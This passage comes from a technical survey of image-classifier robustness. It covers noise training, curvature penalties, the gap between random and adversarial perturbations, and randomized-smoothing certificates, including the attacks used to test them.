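| Gaussian noise, updates scaled to 2.0 | 26.9 | 43.5 | 41.9 |
| Gaussian noise, no rescaling | 27.6 | 43.1 | 41.8 |

Without rescaling, noise cut the corruption error by 9.5 points and raised the clean error by 1.9. Small noisy updates gave about half the robustness gain, apparently without raising the clean error, which fell by 0.8 points. Each of the two clean-error figures has a standard error of 0.3, so this improvement is less certain than the one on corrupted images. The benefit extends to corruptions that aren't noise, such as snow (last column). All of these corruptions are random, so the results don't measure resistance to perturbations that an attacker chooses.

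The gains were smaller when they fine-tuned models pretrained on ImageNet. Gaussian noise lowered a vision transformer's clean error from 20.1% to 19.5% and its corruption error from 69.5% to 66.1%. For a ResNet-50, clean error fell from 25.8% to 25.5% and corruption error from 89.1% to 88.2%. Noise is also fairly weak against corruption compared with richer changes to the training images. On CIFAR-100, AugMix, an existing method that mixes several altered versions of each image, reached a corruption error of 36.9% without added noise and 35.3% with interleaved Gaussian noise.

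Wiemann and colleagues derive the trace penalty for Gaussian noise, but it doesn't explain why alternating noisy and clean passes should help. To second order, using noise in one pass out of six gives the same average penalty as using it in every pass with a sixth of the variance. Wiemann and colleagues think the alternation helps the optimiser escape poor minima, while the clean passes stop it from losing fine detail. A run with constant, weaker noise would help test this.

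They also tried impulse noise, which turns randomly chosen pixel values fully on or off. It lowered the ResNet-50's clean error more than Gaussian noise did, to 25.1%, but helped the transformer less. Impulse noise pushes bright values down and dark ones up, so its mean isn't zero. The linear term in the expansion therefore doesn't vanish, and the trace is no longer the leading effect. At their highest setting, the noise replaces 65% of the values, and no expansion around the original image is likely to describe the effect of such a large change.

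### Noise that follows the data

When we add noise to an input, we assume that its label stays correct nearby. Jacobsen and colleagues studied data on curved surfaces in three dimensions, where this assumption may fail. One such surface is the Swiss roll, a sheet rolled up so that points on neighbouring turns are close in space but far apart along the sheet. Ordinary noise can move a point towards the next turn, where the correct output may be quite different.

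They trained three-layer networks to predict a number at each point, mostly from 200 training points, and chose the best noise level for each method. On the Swiss roll, ordinary Gaussian noise gave the same squared error as no noise. Noise confined to the plane tangent to the surface reduced the error to 0.62 times that level, and two kinds of noise that followed the surface reduced it to 0.47 and 0.46 times. The standard errors of these three ratios were 0.06 or 0.07. On the other five surfaces, no method differed clearly from training without noise.

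Noise within the tangent plane penalises only the slope along the data surface, so the network's output can still change quickly in the perpendicular direction. Jacobsen and colleagues expect the advantage to be larger for high-dimensional data, where almost all of an ordinary noise vector points away from the surface. They haven't tested this on images. The method also requires estimating the surface first, and the exact surface is unknown for photographs.

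## Why noise training falls short of adversarial robustness

Training on noisy images makes a classifier more tolerant of random corruption, but an attacker doesn't choose perturbations at random. A fair comparison gives the attacker's perturbation and the noise the same ℓ2 norm ε and measures how much each raises the loss.

### The √d gap

Suppose the loss is linear near x, with gradient g. An attacker who moves x a distance ε along g raises the loss by ε‖g‖. For random noise of the same length, the average change in the loss is zero, and the typical change is about ε‖g‖/√d in either direction, where d is the number of input dimensions. The attack's effect is therefore larger by a factor of √d, which is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image and 388 for a 224 × 224 colour photograph.

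Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, prove that the same factor applies to the distance at which a linear classifier fails. To change the label, a perturbation in a random direction must be roughly √d times as long as the shortest adversarial one. An attacker who can search only a random subspace of m dimensions needs a perturbation about √(d/m) times as long as the shortest one, which is only 10 times as long when the subspace has 1% of the dimensions. Franceschi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, derives the √d scaling for both kinds of noise and finds that the predictions match deep image classifiers well.

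The gap carries over to training. Take a linear output with slope w, a squared loss and a current error r. The worst-case loss is

½(|r| + ε‖w‖)² = ½r² + ε|r|‖w‖ + ½ε²‖w‖²,

while the average loss over random perturbations of length ε is

½r² + ε²‖w‖²/(2d).

Noise training has no counterpart to the middle term, and its penalty on the squared slope is d times weaker. Matching the last term requires σ = ε in every coordinate, which makes the typical noise vector 55 times as long as the attack. For an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, with pixels between 0 and 1, this means noise with σ = 0.5 on every pixel, which would obscure most of the picture.

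### The mean eigenvalue and the largest one

Curvature can widen the gap between adversarial and random perturbations from a factor of √d to as much as d. If the gradient is zero and the loss is quadratic, an attacker can raise the loss by ½ε² times the largest eigenvalue of H. Random noise of the same length raises it on average by ½ε² times the mean eigenvalue, tr H/d. If one eigenvalue is 100 and the other 3,071 are zero, the mean is about 0.03. With ε = 0.5, the attacker then raises the loss by 12.5, while noise raises it by about 0.004 on average.

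The trainer can also lower the trace without reducing the curvature in the dangerous direction. Changing one of the zero eigenvalues to −100 brings the trace to zero, and changing it to −200 makes the penalty negative, but the attacker still gains 12.5. This is a serious flaw in an explicit trace penalty. It matters less with actual noise, because cross-entropy is never negative, so smoothing can lower the loss at an input by at most its original value. Once the classifier fits an input well, negative curvature can barely lower the loss further, but the dilution over 3,072 directions remains.

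Yu, Su and Zhu (2026), in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, also warn that positive and negative terms can cancel in the trace of the weight Hessian. They instead use the root mean square of its diagonal entries. This is safer but can still miss curvature, since the Hessian of 5x₁x₂ has eigenvalues of 5 and −5 but only zeros on its diagonal.

### Penalising squared curvature

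Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues designed curvature regularisation (CURE), a penalty that avoids the cancellation. It starts from the sum of the squared eigenvalues. Squares can't cancel, and squaring gives large eigenvalues most of the weight. One eigenvalue of 100 adds 10,000 to the sum, while 3,071 eigenvalues of −0.04 would make the trace negative but add only about 5 to the sum of squares.

For a vector z of independent standard normal numbers,

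E‖Hz‖² = E[zᵀH²z] = tr(H²) = λ₁² + … + λ_d²,

and Hz is approximately (∇L(x + hz) − ∇L(x))/h, the same finite difference that PGN uses. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues keep the step h finite on purpose. A ReLU network's logits have no second derivative between kinks, but two gradients a distance h apart will differ if a kink lies between them.

A random probe would run into the √d gap again. If z has length 1 and H has a single large eigenvalue λ, then ‖Hz‖ is typically λ/√d, compared with λ for a probe along the eigenvector. Averaging many random probes would solve this, but each one costs a backward pass. CURE therefore uses one probe, in the direction of the gradient's signs, because the gradient tends to line up with the most curved direction. On CIFAR-10 the cosine between the gradient and the top eigenvector averaged 0.43 in an ordinary network and 0.90 after adversarial fine-tuning.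 For two random vectors it would be about 0.02. The trainer then minimises

L(x) + γ‖∇L(x + hz) − ∇L(x)‖²,

where γ sets the strength of the penalty. (The paper gives h = 1.5 for pixels from 0 to 255, which would shift each pixel by only 0.03. On a 0–1 scale, the same h shifts each pixel by about 7 of the 255 levels, close to the attack budget, and that seems a more plausible setting.)

This alignment also explains why the largest eigenvalue predicts robustness so well when the quadratic approximation holds. In the first section's example with a largest eigenvalue of 5, the lower bound on the shortest successful perturbation was 0.46. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also prove an upper bound, which depends on the cosine. At a cosine of 0.9, the upper bound is 0.48, only 0.02 above the lower bound.

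Mustafa, Vandermeulen and Kloft (2020), in *Input Hessian Regularization of Neural Networks*, penalise the largest absolute eigenvalue itself, using the Hessian of the margin between two logits. Their lower bound on the perturbation has the same form, but it uses the greatest curvature anywhere within the radius, so it doesn't assume the function is quadratic. Training takes a lot of computation because finding the most curved direction requires ten steps of gradient ascent for each wrong class. In results they call preliminary, the method beat a penalty on slope alone on Fashion-MNIST, but adversarial training did better at perturbation sizes up to 4.0.

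CURE came fairly close to adversarial training on CIFAR-10. The table gives accuracy on clean images and on images perturbed by 20 steps of PGD with an ℓ∞ budget of 8 on the 0–255 scale. The figures for adversarial training come from Mądry and colleagues.

| Network and test | Ordinary training (%) | CURE (%) | Adversarial training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, clean images | 94.9 | 81.2 | 79.4 |
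| ResNet-18, under PGD | 0.0 | 36.3 | 43.7 |
| Wide ResNet, clean images | 94.6 | 83.1 | 87.3 |
| Wide ResNet, under PGD | 0.0 | 41.4 | 45.8 |

The wide network still had 41.1% accuracy under 100 steps of PGD and 44.5% under SPSA, so obfuscated gradients probably don't explain the result. This result is good evidence that reducing curvature produces much of the robustness that adversarial training achieves. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggest that the remaining gap comes from higher-order effects or poorly chosen settings.

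CURE has lost its main practical advantage, which was that it needed less computation. Its penalty takes two backward passes, compared with a reported figure of around ten for strong adversarial training. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) covers adversarial training that takes only one gradient step per attack. It tests a Wide ResNet with AutoAttack, an ensemble of attacks that needs no tuning and has become the standard test. At a budget of 8/255, plain FGSM training collapsed to 0.0% accuracy, but two variants reached 41.7% and 42.4%. The better variant scored 51.3% under 50 steps of PGD, nine points more than under AutoAttack, so CURE's 41.4% under PGD would probably also be lower under AutoAttack.

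### One error set

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) argue against treating noise and attacks as separate problems in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*. A classifier has one error set, the inputs it gets wrong. The error rate in noise measures how much of the space around an input this set fills, and adversarial robustness measures how far the set is from the input.

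If the boundary of the error set is flat and lies at a distance D from x, only the component of the noise perpendicular to it matters. That component is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, so the error rate is μ = Φ(−D/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and therefore

D = −σΦ⁻¹(μ).

An error rate of 1% at σ = 0.1 puts the nearest error at a distance of 0.23 from the clean image. A typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image is 5.5 away, 24 times as far. On this view, we should expect adversarial examples to be close to the clean image when a classifier makes occasional mistakes in noise.

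To test the formula, Ford and colleagues found the σ that produced a 1% error rate for each test image, then used PGD to look for the nearest error. They tested CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks trained either normally or with noise at σ = 0.4, and an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. For most images, the distance to the nearest error PGD found was close to the prediction. For example, an ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph as a miniature poodle. The formula predicted a poodle error at a distance of 0.246, and PGD found one at 0.189, both far less than the noise's length of 31.

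Their formula is the √d gap in another form, and it also shows why noise training gets stuck.

With σ fixed at 0.1, moving the nearest error from a distance of 0.23 to 0.5 requires the error rate to fall from 1% to about one noisy copy in 3.5 million. If every CIFAR-10 training image were 0.5 from the boundary, 200 passes over all 50,000 images would produce about three misclassified copies. Cross-entropy also responds to correctly classified copies near the boundary, but only weakly when the classifier is confident.

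Training with more noise produces more errors to learn from but makes the task harder. When Ford and colleagues trained and tested each CIFAR-10 network at the same noise level, test accuracy fell from 90.4% at σ = 0.075 to 77.5% at 0.15 and 62.2% at 0.25. Training accuracy never fell below 99.4%, so the networks learned to handle noise on the training images but did not fully generalize this to new ones.

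Noise training and adversarial training each increased both the tolerated noise and the distance to the nearest error, but noise training had the larger effect on tolerated noise and adversarial training on distance. On a benchmark of random corruptions, average accuracy was 81.2% for noise training at σ = 0.1, 80.9% for adversarial training and 76.3% for ordinary training. Several ImageNet defences that relied on obfuscated gradients did not improve robustness to Gaussian noise, so Ford and colleagues recommend testing new defences with such noise, which takes little computation.

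### If the boundary is curved

The half-space formula can be badly wrong when the boundary is curved. The table gives the error rate in noise when either the error region or the correctly classified region is a ball, with the nearest error fixed at a distance of 0.23, σ = 0.1 and 3,072 pixel values.

| Radius of the ball | Error region is the ball | Correct region is the ball |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | almost 0% | almost 100% |
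| 100 | 0.006% | 22% |
| 1,000 | 0.7% | 1.5% |
| Flat boundary | 1% | 1% |

The attacker needs the same perturbation in every case. Changing the error region from a half-space to a ball of radius 100 would greatly improve accuracy under noise, but it wouldn't move the nearest error.

Even slight curvature matters because the noise moves the input so far parallel to the boundary. Over a distance σ√d, a boundary with radius of curvature R departs from its tangent plane by about σ²d/(2R), which is 0.15 when R = 100. Fawzi and colleagues extend their √d result to curved boundaries only if the radius is at least 5d times the distance to the boundary, which is more than 15,000 times that distance for CIFAR-10. Curvatures of opposite sign in different directions cancel, as positive and negative eigenvalues do in the trace. The close fit in Ford and colleagues' experiments therefore doesn't prove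 that the boundaries are flat in every direction.

Ford and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network fit the formula worst, with errors farther from the images than the formula predicted from its noise tolerance. Mądry and colleagues' handwritten-digit network is a more extreme case, because it resists small pixel changes but was only 78.2% accurate in noise with σ = 0.3, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. Ford and colleagues attribute this to the network apparently thresholding pixel values, which makes it far from linear.

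Part of their argument holds for a boundary of any shape. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, if the error rate in noise is μ, at least half of the noisy copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. With 1% errors at σ = 0.1, that distance is again 0.23. The guarantee covers attacks that start from a noisy image, however, and an attacker normally starts from a clean one. (Large noise can also support a guarantee about the clean image if the classifier takes a vote over noisy copies, as the next section explains.)

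### Penalties and adversarial training today

Researchers have long hoped to replace adversarial training with a penalty on the input gradient. *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) reported at least as much robustness as adversarial training. *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (2019) described its version as competitive and reported training on ImageNet in 33 hours on four consumer graphics cards. The most convincing evidence is in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba, 2024), which penalises the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's components, multiplied by ε. To first order, this penalty equals the increase in loss that an ℓ∞ attacker can cause, and symmetric noise averages this first-order term to zero.

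The table shows their ImageNet results. Robust accuracy is under AutoAttack with a budget of 4/255. The Swin transformer uses smooth activations.

| Network | Penalty: clean (%) | Penalty: robust (%) | Adversarial: clean (%) | Adversarial: robust (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin transformer | 77.8 | 51.6 | 77.2 | 56.1 |
| ResNet-50 with GELU | 60.3 | 30.0 | 59.3 | 32.6 |
| ResNet-50 with ReLU | 16.9 | 6.8 | 59.5 | 31.6 |

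The penalty took 63% as long as adversarial training with three-step PGD and came within five points of it on the networks with smooth activations. It failed completely with ReLU, because lowering the gradient norm by gradient descent requires second derivatives, and ReLU doesn't provide useful ones. Dauphin and colleagues had the same problem with a gradient penalty on the weights. This may help explain why earlier results were mixed.

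The saving in computation isn't guaranteed either. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026), which concerns the stability of explanations rather than predictions, found explicit curvature penalties about four times slower than ordinary training. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured almost the same slowdown, 3.9 times, for three-step adversarial training. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) instead uses a regularised objective that avoids input gradients. This improved robustness but, with standard settings, lowered test accuracy by 1–2%.

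Other researchers keep adversarial training and adjust the curvature of the network's activations. *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* replaced ReLU with SiLU, a smooth function with low curvature, and cut the gap between robust accuracy on training and test images from 33 points to 7. But the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell slightly, from 51.1% to 49.4%. Yu and colleagues argue that too little curvature limits what the network can express, which may explain the drop. Across three forms of adversarial training, they found that robust accuracy under AutoAttack peaked when the activation's largest second derivative was between 4 and 10, while SiLU's is only 0.5. They trained each setting only once, so the exact range is uncertain, but their results don't support making curvature as low as possible.

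## Classifiers that average over noise and carry a guarantee

A classifier trained on noisy images still predicts from a single image and has no proven protection against attack. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) also add noise at prediction time. An ordinary network, the base classifier, labels many copies of the image, each with its own Gaussian noise, and the smoothed classifier returns the most common label. If that label wins by a wide enough margin, no perturbation with an ℓ2 length below a certain value, called the certified radius, can change the smoothed classifier's prediction.

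### The certified radius

Let p_A be the probability that the base classifier gives a noisy copy the winning label, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. The winner stays the same for every perturbation shorter than

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the two inverses are 2.33 and −2.33, so the radius is 1.16. On CIFAR-10 the noise has a typical length of about 28, or 24 times the radius.

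To prove the formula, suppose first that there are only two classes. Moving the image by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. The new cloud puts more weight than the old one on points that lie far out in the direction of δ, and less on points in the opposite direction. The worst possible base classifier therefore makes all its errors as far out along δ as it can. Its error region is a half-space perpendicular to δ, and since its errors have probability 1 − p_A, the boundary is σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from the image. After the move, the boundary is closer by ‖δ‖, and the winning label keeps a probability of

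Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ).

This lower bound is above one half as long as ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p_A). In the example, a perturbation of length 0.5 leaves the winner with at least 91% of the votes, and one of length 1.0 leaves it with at least 63%. With more classes, the runner-up's probability can rise to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖/σ). Setting this equal to the winner's lower bound and solving for ‖δ‖ gives R.

The proof uses no Taylor expansion and assumes nothing about the base classifier. It couldn't use the Hessian trace, because the base classifier outputs a label, which has no curvature except where it jumps. The dimension d doesn't appear in R because only the component of the noise along δ matters to the proof.

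*Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) gives a second proof, which differentiates the smoothed function. By Stein's identity, the slope of p_A in a direction u is the expected value of ξᵀu, counted as zero for noise vectors that don't lead to class A, divided by σ². Among all base classifiers with the same p_A, this slope is largest for one that assigns class A to a half-space. Φ⁻¹(p_A) therefore changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance, which gives the same radius.

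With two classes, the radius equals Ford and colleagues' estimate of the distance to a network's nearest error. For the vote, the radius is a guaranteed minimum for that distance, whatever the shape of the boundary. The guarantee doesn't cover the base classifier, which may misclassify a point very close to the image. The vote can also be wrong where the base classifier is right, as it would be for the ball-shaped correct region of radius 10 in the previous section.

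Cohen and colleagues also prove that p_A and p_B alone can't guarantee a larger radius, provided the two add up to at most 1. For any perturbation longer than the radius, there is a base classifier with the same two probabilities for which the vote changes. Earlier guarantees for the same kind of vote had smaller radii.

### Certifying with samples

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They label 100 noisy copies to guess the winning class, then label 100,000 fresh copies and use the number that fall in that class to compute a lower confidence limit for p_A, which is wrong at most 0.1% of the time. For p_B they use one minus this limit, which simplifies the radius to σΦ⁻¹(p_A), with the limit in place of p_A. If the limit is not above one half, the procedure abstains. When 99,000 of the 100,000 copies agree and σ = 0.5, the certified radius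 is about 1.145, slightly below the 1.163 that a known p_A of 0.99 would give.

The number of noisy copies limits the radius that can be certified. Even if the classifier gives all 100,000 copies the same label, the lower limit for p_A is 0.99993, so the radius can't exceed 3.81σ. Certifying 4σ takes about 220,000 copies, and 5σ takes about 24 million.

The base classifier has to recognise very noisy images for the vote to be right, so Cohen and colleagues train it with noise of the same σ. They measure certified accuracy at radius r, the percentage of test images that the procedure labels correctly and certifies to at least r. The table gives their results for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

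| Radius | σ | Certified accuracy (%) | Accuracy without an attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 49 | 67 |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 37 | 57 |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 12 | 44 |

They also list 19% at a radius of 2.0 with σ = 0.5, but that noise level can't certify a radius above 1.9 with 100,000 samples, so the figure probably belongs to σ = 1.0. For scale, a perturbation of length 1.0 can change a thousand pixel values by 8 levels each.

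### Attacking the vote

An attacker can test how far robustness extends beyond the certified radius by searching for adversarial perturbations slightly longer than that radius. Cohen and colleagues ran PGD under an ℓ2 budget on the averaged loss, which is the smoothed objective of the earlier sections and is here the same as EoT. They used 20 steps, with 1,000 noisy copies per step. They acknowledged that this was not the objective of interest, because an attacker needs to change the majority label and a high average loss doesn't guarantee that.

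Let F be the probability that the network gives to the correct class, so that L = −log F. The averaged loss is E[−log F]. Salman and colleagues take the average before the logarithm and maximise −log E[F], an attack they call SmoothAdv. A small example shows why the order matters. Suppose there are two classes and ten noisy copies:

| Value of F on the ten copies | E[−log F] | −log E[F] | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
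| 0.9 on nine, 0.000001 on one | 1.48 | 0.21 | right, 9 to 1 |
| 0.4 on all ten | 0.92 | 0.92 | wrong, 0 to 10 |

An attacker who maximises the averaged loss prefers the first row, where a single disastrous copy outweighs nine good ones. SmoothAdv prefers the second.

For small noise, we can compute the difference from the expansion in the second section. The average of F is F + (σ²/2)ΔF, so

−log E[F] ≈ −log F − (σ²/2) ΔF/F.

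For the averaged loss, we need the Laplacian of log F, which is ΔF/F − ‖∇F‖²/F². Hence

E[−log F] ≈ −log F − (σ²/2) ΔF/F + (σ²/2) ‖∇F‖²/F².

The last term is the whole difference, and since ∇F/F = ∇log F, it equals (σ²/2)‖∇log F‖². The averaged loss therefore rewards the attacker for finding steep points, which do nothing for the vote. Because ∇log F = −∇L, we can also write

−log E[F] ≈ L + (σ²/2)(tr H − ‖∇L‖²).

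So the Hessian trace of the loss is the wrong correction for an attack on the average prediction. For the logistic unit from an earlier section, with ‖w‖ = 10 and σ = 0.1, the trace is 9 whether the correct class has probability 0.9 or 0.1, but the squared gradient is 1 in the first case and 81 in the second. To second order, smoothing changes SmoothAdv's objective by +0.04 in the first case and −0.36 in the second, where the actual change is about −0.29. Once the unit misclassifies most noisy copies, the noise moves some of them back to the correct side of the decision boundary.

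The noise in these experiments is far too large for either expansion, but the gradients show the same contrast at any σ. With m noisy copies, the averaged loss gives every copy's gradient the same weight, 1/m. SmoothAdv's gradient is

(Σ F_i ∇L_i) / (Σ F_i),

so a copy counts in proportion to the probability that its correct class still has. In the first row of the table, the copy that the attacker has already won gets almost no weight.

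SmoothAdv's objective is only a proxy for the vote. If F gives the correct class a probability of 0.55 on six noisy copies and 0.05 on four, the average is 0.35, but the correct class still wins the vote six to four. Salman and colleagues note that a sharper softmax would bring the objective closer to the vote but make it harder to optimise.

Salman and colleagues tested SmoothAdv on Cohen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 models. With one noisy copy per step, it did worse than ordinary PGD on the base classifier, but it became stronger with more copies, up to about 128. They also tried using Stein's identity to estimate the gradient of E[F] from the values of F alone, and found the attack quite weak. They attribute this to the variance of the estimate, and a rough calculation supports them. With 128 copies, σ = 0.5 and F near 0.9, the sampling error has a length of about 9, while the true gradient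 can't be longer than 0.8. Paired queries, as in NES, would remove most of this error.

### Training against the attack

Salman and colleagues then used the attack for adversarial training. At each step they perturb the training image to fool the smoothed classifier, make noisy copies of the perturbed image, and update the weights on those copies. The certificate is the same as before, so any gain comes from a better base classifier. The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10.

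| Radius | Noise training (%) | SmoothAdv training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 61 | 73 |
| 0.5 | 43 | 58 |
| 1.0 | 22 | 38 |
| 1.5 | 13 | 29 |
| 2.0 | 7 | 18 |
| 2.25 | 4 | 16 |

Each entry is the best of several models at that radius, and Salman and colleagues searched over many more settings than Cohen and colleagues did. But gains of 11 to 16 points on 10,000 test images are too large for selection to explain. The newer models' certified accuracies exceed the older models' accuracy under attack. Pretraining on small ImageNet images raised certified accuracy at radius 0.25 to 80%. On ImageNet itself, certified accuracy rose from 49% to 56% at radius 0.5 and from 19% to 28% at radius 2.0.

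It is less clear how much of this comes from the order of the logarithm and the average. Salman and colleagues call the order crucial and cite the weakness of Cohen and colleagues' attacks as evidence. But they trained all their ImageNet models with one noisy copy per image, which makes the two objectives identical, so the ImageNet gains must come from adversarial training on noisy images. On CIFAR-10, models trained with up to eight copies tended to do better. The order could explain this, but so could a less noisy gradient. Comparing both objectives with eight copies would separate the two explanations.

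Computing the perturbations with the noise already in place does seem to matter. Salman and colleagues also trained on adversarial examples for the base classifier, with and without noise added afterwards, and both versions gave lower certified accuracy.

### Two uses of derivatives

The certified radius depends only on how often each label occurs, not on where the errors lie. *Tight Second-Order Certificates for Randomized Smoothing* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) also uses the length of the gradient of p_A. In the worst case of the original proof, the error region is a half-space and this gradient is as long as it can be. If the measured gradient is shorter, the error region can't be a half-space. In the new worst case, the correct region is a slab between two parallel error regions.

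The extra information helps most when the gradient is zero, which forces the two error regions to be equal. With p_A = 0.6, the radius grows from 0.25σ to 0.68σ. With p_A = 0.99, it grows only from 2.33σ to 2.58σ, so the radius in our example would grow from 1.16 to at most 1.29. A zero gradient only requires the errors to balance in two opposite directions, not to surround the image, so an attacker can still move the image toward one of them. Levine and colleagues prove that no certificate can guarantee a larger radius using only p_A and the size of the gradient, and they describe this as a negative result.

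Sampling error removes much of the gain. Their gradient estimate needs a number of samples proportional to d, and even on digits shrunk to 7 × 7 pixels they saw no significant improvement below 10 million samples. Their alternative, dipole smoothing, classifies x + ξ and x − ξ as a pair. If both are errors, a perturbation in one direction can't move the image towards both. This version doesn't depend on d and gave modest improvements on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, mostly for images with small radii.

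Campbell, Finlay and Oberman (2020), in *Adversarial Boot Camp*, use derivatives to avoid sampling at prediction time. They train a new network v to imitate an existing network f while penalising its slope:

½‖v(x) − f(x)‖² + (σ²/2)‖∇v(x)‖².

On ImageNet, the first term compares softmax outputs. The idea comes from the heat equation. If the data are spread evenly, the best v satisfies v − f = σ²Δv, which is one discrete step of heat flow. A single pass through v should then approximate the average of f over noise.

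The approximation is rough. It uses the same slope penalty as the section on noise training, where the penalty flattened a gentle wave twice as much as noise did. Halving the penalty would correct that, but a wave with kσ = 2 would then keep 0.33 of its height, compared with 0.135 under noise. The approximation also assumes that the data are spread evenly through the space of images, and photographs aren't.

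On ImageNet, one pass through the data was enough to train v, and prediction took 0.011 seconds on a graphics card, compared with 0.093 for the vote. The median perturbation that fooled the network was 2.76 under PGD, close to the 2.68 for Cohen and colleagues' model and below the 3.56 for SmoothAdv training. But Campbell and colleagues attacked the two voting models through the averaged loss, so those two figures may be too high.

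They call their single-pass network v certified, but neither of their two results rules out a small perturbation that changes its prediction. Their bound on the perturbation assumes that v is exactly a Gaussian average, which a trained network is not. They also apply Cohen and colleagues' procedure, but it adds noise to v's input again and certifies the resulting vote rather than v's single-pass prediction.

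### Accuracy, and one σ for every image

The radius is proportional to σ, but noise also destroys details that the base classifier needs. In the ImageNet table above, raising σ from 0.25 to 1.0 lowers accuracy without an attack from 67% to 44%. Better base classifiers lose less accuracy. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) reports that the highest certified accuracies at small radii come from removing the noise with a diffusion model and then classifying the cleaned image. This method resembles the purifier in the section on noisy defences, except that the vote provides a proof of robustness.

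Sun and colleagues address the other half of the problem, which is that the best σ varies greatly from image to image. Choosing the best σ for each test image would invalidate the proof, because the attacker's version of the image might get a different σ. They prove that the certificate still holds if σ stays constant throughout the certified ball. To ensure this, they use two votes. In the first, a network predicts the best σ from a fixed list for each noisy copy of the image, and the winning σ has a certified radius R_σ. The second vote uses that σ to classify the image and has a certified radius R_c. The prediction is safe up to the smaller of the two radii.

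Each vote gets half of the permitted failure probability. With 100,000 samples, this lowers the cap on the radius only slightly, from 3.81σ to 3.79σ. To train the first network, Sun and colleagues certify each training image at every σ on the list, using only 100 samples per σ, and record which σ gives the largest radius.

On CIFAR-10, they report relative improvements over earlier input-dependent methods of 15.6%, 20.0% and 15.7% at radii of 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0. If an earlier method certified 40% of images, a relative improvement of 20% would bring it to 48%. On ImageNet, they report advantages of 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% at radii of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5. Prediction takes about 60% more computation than a single vote. Each image still has a trade-off between noise and detail, but an image that tolerates only a little noise no longer limits how much noise the others can receive.

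### Small changes to every pixel

Many attacks in the earlier sections have an ℓ∞ budget, which an ℓ2 certificate covers poorly. With d input values, a perturbation within an ℓ∞ budget of ε can have an ℓ2 norm as large as ε√d, so a certified radius r guarantees safety only for ℓ∞ budgets up to r/√d. A budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 requires a radius of 1.74, which SmoothAdv training reaches for about a quarter of the images. On ImageNet, a budget of 4/255 requires a radius of 6.1, well beyond 3.5, the largest radius that Salman and colleagues list.

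The conversion is still useful at smaller budgets. Salman and colleagues certified 68.2% of CIFAR-10 images at 2/255, compared with 63.8% for the best earlier method they list. On ImageNet at 1/255, they certified 38.2%, up from 28.6% for Cohen and colleagues' model.

Cohen and colleagues point out that larger images tolerate more noise. If a classifier first averages each 2 × 2 block of pixels, σ can double without increasing the noise in the averaged image, so the radius doubles. But the number of pixel values d quadruples, so √d also doubles, and the ℓ∞ guarantee, which is the radius divided by √d, stays the same. Sun and colleagues mention a two-stage method from 2024 that instead splits a fixed noise budget to certify against ℓ∞ perturbations, though they say it doesn't extend to ℓ2.

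### The cost of sampling

Certifying one ImageNet picture took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds on a single graphics card. Prediction without a certificate needs far fewer noisy copies of the picture. With 100 copies, prediction took 0.15 seconds and reached 65% accuracy at σ = 0.25, but the classifier abstained on 12% of images. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%.

Better statistics can certify a larger radius from the same samples. The usual shortcut of setting p_B to 1 − p_A certifies nothing when p_A is below one half, but with p_A = 0.4 and p_B = 0.1, the full formula gives a radius of 0.51σ. The full formula requires confidence limits that hold for every class at once, and the standard correction divides the permitted failure probability by the number of classes, which is 1,000 on ImageNet.

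Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, avoid most of this penalty by grouping the classes. Their method uses a first batch of samples to identify the leading class and the runner-up, then puts the remaining classes in a single group. If that group has more votes than the runner-up, the method removes some classes from it and treats them separately. At a total failure probability of 0.001, using three groups instead of 1,000 classes shrinks the margin of error on each probability by nearly 30%.

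### What the certificate leaves open

Smoothed classifiers often withstand larger perturbations than their certificates guarantee. The certificate must hold even for the worst base classifier with the observed vote, whose output jumps at a flat boundary. A real network's output may change more gradually, so Delattre and colleagues derive a larger radius from a limit on how fast it can change. This loses some of the original proof's generality, because the exact limit is intractable to compute for a large network and the available upper bounds are often very loose.

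In other ways, a certified classifier is less secure than its radius suggests. The guarantee covers the ideal vote over infinitely many copies, but a deployed classifier uses a finite number and may abstain. With 100 copies and a failure probability of 0.1%, it abstains unless at least 67 votes fall on one side. In our example with a radius of 1.16, a perturbation of length 0.94 can reduce the winner's share to 67%, and the classifier would then abstain about half the time. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this attack and suggest certifying a wider margin. For a system that has to act on every image, frequent abstention may be as harmful as a wrong label.

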